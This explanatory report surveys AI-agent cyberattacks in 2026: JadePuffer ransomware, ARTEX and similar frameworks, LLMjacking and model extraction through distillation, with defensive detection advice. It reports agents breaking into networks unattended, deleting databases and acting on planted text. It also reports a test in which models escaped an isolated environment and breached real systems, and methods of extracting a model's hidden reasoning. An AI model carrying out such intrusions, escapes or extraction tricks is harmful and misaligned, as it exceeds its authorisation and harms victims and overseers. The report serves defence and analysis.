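The agents worked alone for longer in the theft of login details that Google reported in September 2026. The attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems and needed less than six hours to build and launch a system for finding weaknesses and collecting passwords. According to CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors as they occurred and changed the internet addresses they used, all without continuous human input.

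The stolen credentials belonged to other organisations. The system ran inside the victim's cloud, so its traffic came from legitimate addresses and was harder for defenders to notice. A person still wrote or supplied the agents' instructions, and the published account does not attribute the original break-in to an agent. "Without continuous input" also does not rule out occasional intervention, so this case lies somewhere between a supervised and an unattended agent.

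It is hard to judge how fast six hours is, because there is no figure for how long a skilled person would need for the same job. Google found it significant that the agents had combined the methods so quickly and independently, though it did not regard the methods themselves as new.

Google also found an exposed server with a system called Recon, whose files included instructions and stored memory for agents. Recon later reappeared with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The dashboard shows that someone was running credential theft as a continuing business, but the number of secrets does not show how many were stolen by agents.

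### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack that the cloud security firm Sysdig considers the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. The agent entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a flaw that had been public since 2025. It searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, and tried default passwords on nearby systems. It then used the server to attack its real target, a company's database server that was exposed to the internet.

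On the target, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the attacker had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

Sysdig inferred from the activity that an agent was involved. It never saw the agent's prompts and does not know which model it used. In the best example, the agent created an administrator account but could not log in. Within 12 seconds it was testing two possible explanations at once, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent a 15-line correction that worked. It also made specific corrections after other failures. For instance, when a server returned data in an unexpected format, the next program could read that format. A conventional program would have needed instructions prepared in advance for each of these failures.

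The agent also read and acted on ordinary text that someone had planted on the server, and did so in sessions weeks apart. This is probably the best evidence that the agent was a language model, since a scanner would not have understood the text. The planted text, and Clark's mention of a "jail" where one stolen file ended up, suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy, though Clark does not call it one. If it was, Sysdig could record everything the agent did there, but Sysdig saw the attack on the real victim only from the outside.

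The evidence is weaker for the claim that the model drove the operation "end-to-end". In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person chose the victim, set up the servers and started the operation. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password earlier, although Clark's report calls its origin unknown. Sysdig saw no sign that anyone approved the destruction, so JadePuffer was probably close to an unattended agent once the attack had begun. But investigators cannot tell from the victim's side whether a person was watching.

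The attack was not well designed for making money. The program displayed the encryption key once and did not save it or send it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. But the key may survive in the attacker's logs, because the agent reacted to its programs' errors and so evidently received their output. The payment address was a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so Sysdig could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the attacker owned the wallet.

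Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, sees these errors as the work of an amateur. He complains in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that many reports apply the name JadePuffer to the model and overlook the person directing it. The criticism is fair, but it is still worrying that an amateur can destroy a company's databases. The errors probably kept the attacker from collecting a ransom, but they did not protect the victim.

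### UAT-10147

In another case, Cisco Talos noticed in early 2026 that an infected machine was contacting a server whose files were open to anyone. Its report *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes the server and the group behind it, which Talos calls UAT-10147. The group steals data and manipulates search results for money. Its server held a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack, divided into 17 files because scanning them all at once would have taken too long. Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, China, Canada and Vietnam.

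The group used PentestGPT, a framework that uses a model to guide security tests, to scan web servers and run exploits, and it broke into at least one website this way. It had also installed DeepAudit, which looks for flaws in source code, but Talos did not see the group attack anyone through a flaw that DeepAudit had found.

Much of the other evidence consists of documents and scripts that Talos believes a model wrote. A nine-part guide explains how to exploit a weakness in Microsoft web servers whose secret keys have leaked. It includes lessons from failed attempts. One test, for example, could never have worked because the server replies before the attacker's command has finished. Another part of the guide records technical details of a break-in at a real organisation. Scripts found with the guide installed malware, copied out information and checked where the attackers could save files.

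The guide was written for a human reader, which also suggests that a person was going to follow it. The attackers sometimes installed their search fraud malware by hand, and elsewhere they used conventional scripts that don't need an AI model. Talos calls the operation "semi-autonomous", which seems right for PentestGPT but too strong for the rest, much of which looks more like a person working with very detailed advice.

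The group's malware supports this reading. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities* concludes with medium confidence that AI and human expertise together produced a rootkit, a program that hides other malware deep in the operating system. Talos cites explanations an expert would not need and three labelled methods for a job that requires only one. Like other inferences from style, these signs are evidence only of who wrote the code.

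### How much the operator's skill matters

Cisco Talos has also collected prompt logs and instruction files that many attackers left on computers where they used AI tools. It found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve. One French-speaking operator had approved 121 types of command in advance, so the model rarely needed his permission to continue. His system worked through a list of 9,180 hosts, and he collected files from 54 of them (0.6%). The model had helped him build the system quickly, but the code contained faulty detection rules and features that did not work as described.

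In another set of logs, a model carried out more than 500 commands for a Portuguese-speaking tester. Talos could not establish whether all of this work was authorised. At one point the model tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login, which shows that a large number of automated actions is poor evidence of results.

Hephaestus, a framework that divided the work of a break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks, got much further. Talos reports that it could go from reconnaissance to lasting access with no human action. Its operators compromised a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos describes Hephaestus as a toolkit for security testing and warns that it is hard to tell whether users of such tools have a client's permission. If the break-ins were unauthorised, both Hephaestus and Google's exploit_agent attacked real organisations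 unattended.

### From assistant to operator

Check Point Research wrote in July 2026 that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator" and now ran the operation, citing Chinese-linked espionage and the Mexican breach. "Operator" is a fair description of the hands-on work, since models issued the commands inside victims' networks in both cases. But saying that AI ran the operation overstates its role, because the spies approved each major stage and the attacker in the Mexican breach wrote more than a thousand prompts. As Google described it in its report of 16 November, exploit_agent is a better example of AI running an operation than either of Check Point's.

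A few striking cases also do not show that most attackers have made this change. Only 54 of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' analysis used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, so this is not a rate for all attackers, but it suggests that most were still using Claude for other work.

Sophos found that AI was shortening attacks but had not produced new types of attack, "at least not yet". The cases support this. GTG-1002 used standard tools, JadePuffer exploited a login bypass from 2021, and one of the flaws in UAT-10147's collection dates from 2010. Sophos is well placed to judge whether a technique is new, but less able to see whether a person or a model chose each command, which is what Check Point's claim is about.

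The two firms are therefore answering different questions, so both can be right, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Sophos's wording could lead readers to underestimate the change, because an attacker who can pursue many targets at once may attack organisations that were previously not worth the trouble. Readers of Check Point's account could expect unfamiliar attacks, although patching old flaws and changing default passwords would have blocked several of the steps described above.

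No published attack by criminals or spies clearly involved a model that chose its own victim. The closest example was an accident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed and Cisco Talos cites. In a test for which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, models escaped from an isolated environment, combined several real flaws and broke into working systems to reach their objective. This capability is most dangerous when used by someone who can build good scaffolding around it. The group GTG-1002 had the resources to build its own, but attackers can now download ready-made frameworks such as ARTEX.

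## Freely available attack frameworks: ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that directs AI agents through the steps of breaking into a computer system. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals and spies were using it within weeks of its release.

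### How ARTEX works

The operator installs ARTEX on a server and controls it through a console in a web browser. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports that the operator has little to do after entering a target and a goal. A planner agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records their progress and the systems and weaknesses they find in a shared graph, a kind of map of the attack. If one worker finds a password on a forgotten website, for example, the planner can have another worker try it on the company's email system.

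Testers have used most of the tools for years. Such frameworks typically run nmap, which lists the services on a computer, and nuclei, which checks for known flaws. ARTEX has no program of its own for controlling a computer after a break-in, but operators can connect one through MCP, the standard that GTG-1002 also used. Talos found ARTEX on the same servers as VShell and AdaptixC2, which control infected machines, and GoPhish, which sends phishing emails.

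ARTEX also contains no model, so the operator has to connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. On servers that attackers controlled, DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. The FBI attributes this to their abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards when an attacker describes the job as a penetration test. A provider that closes an attacker's account may achieve little, since the attacker can switch to another model. The workers, which the FBI calls "super intelligence (SI) agents", run on the same commercial and open-weight models that other customers use.

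In *What is ARTEX* (2026), an ABC News story republished by the radio station KJLH, Adam Meyers of the US security firm CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the framework to the rest of the car. The story adds that people now use the name ARTEX for all such tools. So a reported "ARTEX attack" may have involved a different framework, unless investigators explain how they identified it.

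Several similar frameworks are older than ARTEX, but far fewer people took them up. PentAGI has a web page where the operator can watch the agents and see a diagram of the attack, and Talos found more than 700 copies that anyone could reach over the internet. HexStrike AI connects hacking tools to programs that many developers already have, such as Claude Code. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* covers seven offensive agents, including PentAGI and PentestGPT, and argues that these agents make flaws easier to find and exploit. In June, a month before ARTEX appeared, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a suspected Chinese group was already using a multi-agent testing framework against Asian technology firms.

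### From publication to the FBI's warning

The FBI says ARTEX was first used maliciously in August at the latest. Within ten weeks of its release, 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked ARTEX to the theft of data from South Korean financial institutions. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker, who is unidentified but believed to speak Chinese, broke into several institutions between late September and early October. The FBI later said the attacker took the information of about 67,000 people.

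The next day, the developer acknowledged the abuse, denied any responsibility for the crimes and removed the project from GitHub, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). But the open-source licence still allowed people to copy the code, and many already had the files. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed several people who were still distributing ARTEX in late November. There is also a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

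The best-documented espionage campaign began after the withdrawal. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group it associates with China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises the findings. For 11 days from 17 October, CrowdStrike watched one ARTEX server attack organisations in at least 14 countries. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in all. It broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably of a third, and into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

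The server sometimes exposed its files to the internet, including transcripts of the agents' work, so the use of AI is about as certain as it can be without a model provider's logs. The link to China and the extent of the break-ins are less certain for outsiders, because neither CrowdStrike nor the press report that Bot Mutiny used cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

The FBI issued its warning on 13 November. Its most quoted statement is that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access "in under three hours". This figure describes the fastest cases, and the FBI does not compare them with attacks by skilled people. The same numbered reference supports both this figure and the ConnectWise Cloud Backup case, in which a compromise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of the customers' own clients, so both may come from one publisher. The FBI relied on outside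 researchers for its count of exposed consoles. The warning shows that the FBI found these reports credible, but it does not count as separate confirmation of each one.

The warning is more useful on what the agents did inside networks, a stage of attack for which Google's May list of AI uses had no entries. In one step, ARTEX catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and computers. It also looked for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection. Endpoint security software blocked it when it tried to move to the servers that manage such a directory.

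The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. The main cases are a poor test of this claim because one involves an espionage group and the other an unidentified hacker. In an earlier study of attackers' prompt logs, Talos found that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. An unskilled attacker can probably start an ARTEX attack, but may not know what to do with the access it gains.

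The warning caused more alarm because it came out while Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks were suffering disruptions. Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that officials did not link any of the outages to ARTEX.

### The attack on the European Commission

On 19 November the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that hackers had attacked it the month before using a publicly available AI tool. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and said staff had detected the first signs on 22 October. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that Regnier did not name the tool or suggest a motive.

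The name ARTEX comes from Politico, which reported that CERT-EU, the emergency response team for EU institutions, had identified it. CERT-EU is well placed to identify it, but its evidence is not public. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so investigators would not normally find a copy on the victim's computers. They would have to recognise it from its traffic or gain access to the server.

The length of the disruption also comes from press reporting, which said the attack affected staff services for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission confirmed that it had taken several services offline "as a protective measure". Some of the disruption therefore probably resulted from its own response, so ten days is not a measure of the damage the attackers did.

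Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and did not know of any ransom demand. But the Commission had notified "affected individuals", so the attack evidently affected some people. The investigation was still open. The term "AI-generated" also leaves unclear how much of the campaign a model carried out and how much a person directed.

### The NCSC's account

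Five days later Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI but no new weaknesses. Martin reports that the NCSC also found that the tools the agents used gave a typical attacker no capability that was not already available. ARTEX was receiving the most attention, but the NCSC named five other frameworks (Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon) and expected particular tools to "come and go".

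According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, adjust immediately when something fails, and cost little to run. The cost is low because the frameworks are free and are paired with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

Low cost can change who becomes a victim even if every technique is old. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company in 200 has left a usable password exposed and that a skilled person needs an hour to check each company. Finding one such password would take 200 hours on average, which many criminals would not spend. If an agent does each check for a dollar, finding one costs $200 on average, and a small company that was safe because nobody bothered to look loses that protection.

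Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published with Mandiant on 30 October, calls such attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The NCSC agrees that the main change is speed, though its wording sounds almost opposite. Its account is more useful for deciding what to fix, because it adds that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

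The NCSC relies partly on incidents that organisations report to it, and Martin gives no figure for the rise. After ARTEX became famous in October, victims may have been more likely to suspect an AI framework and report it. Reports could therefore have risen faster than attacks.

### What Intezer counted

Intezer, a security firm that sells automated investigation of alerts, tried to measure how far ARTEX had spread. Every copy of the console, including the English translation and renamed versions such as ScopeWeaver, has the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. Intezer searched for this icon in data from Validin, a company that regularly scans the internet and stores what it finds at each address. Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal.

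Other counts are much lower, mostly because they measure something else. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys, another company that scans the internet, found 1,465 exposed hosts.

| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, for Censys | 5 November | 1,465 | Hosts with an exposed console at the time |
| FBI, citing researchers | Early November | Over 1,600 | Exposed consoles |
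| Intezer, in The Hacker News | Final week to 24 November | About 4,200 | Consoles online during the week |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | Every address that had a console at any time |

Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moves to another server counts twice. An operator who moved every eight days from the withdrawal to 24 November would account for about six of the 8,427 addresses. Many consoles also belong to researchers and authorized testers. But the scans miss consoles behind a firewall, which a careful attacker has good reason to use. The total is therefore not a count of attackers, and it could overstate or understate the number of installations.

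TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed consoles in the Censys count were running alongside other malicious tools. This makes those consoles more suspicious, but legitimate testers use some of the same tools, so the share does not show how many of the users are criminals.

The median console stayed online for 8 days, and 1,458 (17%) lasted at least 30 days. The real median is probably longer, because about half of the consoles were still online in the last week of the data and Intezer could not see how long they would last. A console that moved is also counted as two, each with a shorter lifetime.

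Many readers will have seen these figures in a promotional article for Intezer in The Hacker News. The article mentions the problems of double counting and researchers' consoles, but its headline gives the figure of 7,596 new consoles without either caveat. It also argues that companies should watch behaviour because lists of known addresses are not enough, which suits Intezer because it sells alert investigation. Censys drew a different lesson from the same tool. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026) argues that good threat intelligence requires first-hand internet scanning, which Censys sells. These commercial interests don't make the counts wrong, and the method is simple enough for another firm with scan data to repeat.

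### Withdrawal or publicity

ARTEX was already spreading quickly before its developer withdrew it. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, but 831 had appeared in total before the withdrawal. Even if ten had appeared every week in July and August, about 740 must have followed between 1 September and 7 October, or 140 a week. After the withdrawal, the number rose further, to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The Hacker News wrote that the withdrawal "was supposed to slow it down" and that "the opposite happened". The earlier growth also makes it more likely that the rise since September reported by the NCSC was real and not just a result of October's publicity.

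The later jump is hard to explain from the counts alone, because CrowdStrike's report and the withdrawal came only a day apart. The withdrawal was also news, and it may have encouraged people to save and republish the code. But the reports of successful attacks might have produced much the same growth without it.

Copying on GitHub is a clearer sign of the effect of publicity. On 20 November, users were copying the English version to their own accounts about once every two minutes. That rate would produce 720 copies in a day, more than a tenth of the 6,900 that existed by 24 November. By 20 November, six weeks had passed since the withdrawal, but only a week since the FBI's warning and a day since the Commission's confirmation.

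Interest in the tool did not necessarily lead to use. November's publicity produced no comparable jump in installations, and new consoles stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week. Although the English version had nearly 18,500 stars, only 19% of the consoles whose language Intezer could read were in English, while 80% were in Chinese. News of the South Korean attacks and of the withdrawal most likely combined to speed up growth that had already begun. The evidence does not show that leaving the original online would have slowed that growth.

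### Why lists of addresses go out of date

The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists server addresses that attackers have used. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counts 102 of them. The FBI advises companies to check each address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December.

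Many consoles are short-lived, so a list of their addresses may be partly out of date when it appears. Attacks also don't always come from the console's address. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 versions of ARTEX and found that agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes, The Hacker News reports. File fingerprints also help little, because ARTEX itself stays on the attacker's server. Old lists are still useful for searching past records for break-ins that nobody noticed.

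Behaviour is harder for an attacker to change. The Hacker News mentions login attempts exactly one second apart and an application that grants itself new login details. The FBI tells companies to look for failed requests that return in corrected form almost at once, passwords that the intruder tries as soon as they are discovered, and account names created within seconds. Some of these signs also fit PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, which also run on the attacker's server. Legitimate software can produce some of them too, so regularly spaced logins are a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

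ARTEX sometimes includes its own name in the label that a program sends with each web request, which makes it easier to detect. Other attackers add reassuring words such as "authorized" to the label. Both are useful clues for now, but an attacker can remove them by editing a line of text. The NCSC warns that the frameworks are noisy today but that later ones may be designed to be stealthier.

Talos warns that these frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and respond. Constantin reports that the FBI therefore wants companies to isolate affected systems automatically but still require a person to approve payments. Automatic isolation will sometimes cut off a legitimate employee or program, so companies need to decide beforehand which systems they can tolerate disconnecting by mistake.

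## Stolen access to models and copied models

ARTEX needs a model to work, and the NCSC found that some attackers buy access to one from illegal resellers. Some of that access is stolen. Security firms call it LLMjacking when someone uses stolen credentials to run AI models at another person's expense. AI companies also accuse competitors of using false accounts and stolen keys to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them.

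### Why attackers want someone else's account

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists three uses for a stolen key: attackers can sell it, run their computing at its owner's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so its requests blended in with those of real customers. A provider's logs would still show that AI was used for the attack, but would attribute that use to the wrong customer.

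Access can also be valuable because the provider does not sell it to everyone. Anthropic does not serve users in China, Russia or Iran, so people there need an account that appears to be elsewhere. A Russian-speaking criminal took an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that was not yet public. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

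### From a leaked key to a resold account

Many keys leak because developers accidentally leave them in public code, websites or mobile apps. Thieves search for these keys in bulk. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and other secrets. Attackers also steal keys, either from computers they have broken into or through compromised software packages.

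The thief then tests which keys work. Brokers sell the working ones to resellers, who put many keys behind a single address and replace each one when its allowance runs out or its owner cancels it, so the buyer sees only a cheap service. Google reports that attackers also regularly steal keys from One API and New API, two key-sharing platforms popular with people whose governments restrict the internet.

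Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the Recon dashboard, which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, did this testing in real time. The total does not show how many were AI keys or how many still worked.

### What LLMjacking costs the victim

Sysdig (2024) says it first identified LLMjacking in May 2024. According to a summary of Brucato's *LLMjacking*, the attackers in that case got in through a weakness in systems running Laravel, software for building websites. They stole cloud credentials and checked which models these could reach on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, without running any real queries. They meant to sell the access. Brucato estimated that a victim could be charged up to $46,000 a day and lose the use of its own models.

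Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for an attacker who used the most advanced models, such as Claude 3 Opus. The estimate rose because these models cost more to use, so it doesn't show that thieves were stealing more. Both figures are worst cases. Sysdig's best real example is a victim charged $30,000 in three hours. At that rate a full day would cost $240,000, so the estimate is plausible, but a spending limit or an alert would stop many attacks much sooner. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* (September 2026) still gave the $100,000 figure two years after Sysdig calculated it.

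Victims may not notice that someone is using their account to run AI models until the bill arrives. Cryptocurrency mining on a stolen cloud account is easy to spot because it keeps the processors busy, but ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* explains that monitoring processor use does not reveal misuse of a model. Sysdig saw attackers use stolen credentials to switch on models that the victim had never enabled, so even a company that does not use AI can receive a bill for it.

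Microsoft sued one group of resellers. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It accused the network of using exposed customer credentials to reach AI services, altering what the services would do and reselling the access. Microsoft says the network also gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on.

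### Bulk accounts, false resellers and criminal chatbots

Attackers can also open large numbers of accounts themselves. Google saw one Chinese group, UNC6201, try a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is meant to bypass CAPTCHAs and phone verification. Another Chinese group, UNC5673, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Free trials cover part of the cost, and a ban removes only one account from the pool.

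Buyers of cheap access can become victims. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

The criminal chatbot Xanthorox was similarly misleading. Its sellers advertised it as private, but it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, so buyers were sending at least some of their prompts to companies that could read them. Google shut down the accounts it identified.

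An open-weight model does give an attacker that privacy, but the attacker needs hardware to run it. The Chinese group that Techzine identifies as UNC6508 ran such models on systems it had broken into. Its victims therefore paid for the computing, as they would have if it had stolen their keys.

### How researchers measure the trade

There is no count of stolen accounts in use, so researchers rely on partial measures. Sysdig counted the requests to models that it could see and reported a tenfold rise in July 2024. It also reported that the number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of that year. One busy attacker can cause much of such a rise in requests, and attackers can change addresses easily.

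Techzine reports Google's finding that the average price of an AI account on these markets doubled in 2026, and mentions an earlier campaign that resold access at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The average may have risen because demand grew, because bans made accounts scarcer, or because sellers switched to more expensive subscriptions.

Researchers also set up decoy servers that appear to offer a model or contain a key. Legitimate customers have no reason to use a decoy, so almost every request is suspicious, and researchers can record what the visitor tries to do. The server in the JadePuffer case was probably a decoy, and the agent searched it for keys to AI services. Researchers can learn from decoys how thieves find access, but they learn little about the people who later buy it. A single automated scanner can also produce thousands of visits.

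### How model extraction works

Distillation is an ordinary training method in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce answers and trains a "student" model on them. Model extraction uses the same method without the permission of the teacher's owner. The copier first collects questions that cover the abilities it wants, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, often through thousands of accounts, then saves the answers and removes the bad ones. Finally it trains the student to give similar answers. With N saved pairs of questions and answers, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

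L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(answer | question, θ)

Here p is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer. If p is 10%, that pair adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises p to 50%, the pair adds 0.7.

The teacher's parameters do not appear in this formula, and the copier never needs to see them. Stealing the parameters usually requires a break-in or an insider, but it gives the thief an exact copy that works immediately. An extracted model only resembles the original, and the copier still has to pay for training. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on the most advanced models by the state-backed groups it tracked. By September 2026, according to Techzine, Google was also reporting thefts of organisations' own AI models in fields such as healthcare and government.

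Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most useful for training a copy, because the copy learns more from the steps than from the result alone. Providers therefore hide the full reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude also used to return a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got it to turn back into text in a new session. Anthropic has since made it harder to alter the conversation around the hidden reasoning.

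### The accusations by Google and Anthropic

In February 2026 Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. In the same report, Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. Techzine reports that by September some campaigns had exceeded 100 million prompts.

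In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fortune (2026). In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic.

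In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from the report's totals, taking "May to July" to mean three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
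| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two are SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a resale service through a shell company.

These totals include more than training data. Zhipu used most of the exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

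In a joint advisory in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's report. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the model providers hold the logs, so the advisory is probably not fully independent of the providers' claims.

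Officials have been less consistent about how well the method works. The advisory says it makes an advanced model much faster and cheaper to develop. But in an April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios called such copying a "fragile" foundation and doubted that the resulting models would be reliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

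### The replies

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

The Chinese government has replied more directly. Its embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The foreign ministry rejected Anthropic's September report as a smear (Now Finance, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*). The commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That defence does not address the more specific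 claims about false accounts and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the accounts were for.

Critics outside China have objected too. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that makes the company both victim and hero, and calls its talk of theft "somewhat loaded". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many people called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on material from the internet and had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books. TechInformed points out that Anthropic's restrictions on distillation come from its contract terms, not from copyright law. A political scientist at the research organisation RAND suggested that the February accusation might also strengthen the case against selling more chips to China.

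These motives are a reason for caution, but they do not make the accusations false. Anthropic can see the requests, so it probably has good evidence that someone tried to extract Claude's reasoning. Outsiders can be less sure which company was behind each account, because they cannot check how Anthropic worked this out.

### Why copying looks like heavy use

A provider cannot identify copying from the volume of requests alone. Millions of similar requests may come from a company that is collecting training data or from one that uses the model to answer customers or test software.

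The volume per account can be even less informative. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy programming agent might send that many. Moonshot's 300,000 customer requests went through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Many of those requests were real work by real people, so their content would have looked ordinary too.

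Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts and for requests designed to extract reasoning. When it banned one group of accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another. But some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Requests from companies that share a reseller are hard to tell apart, so a provider could attribute some to the wrong company.

### Who is harmed

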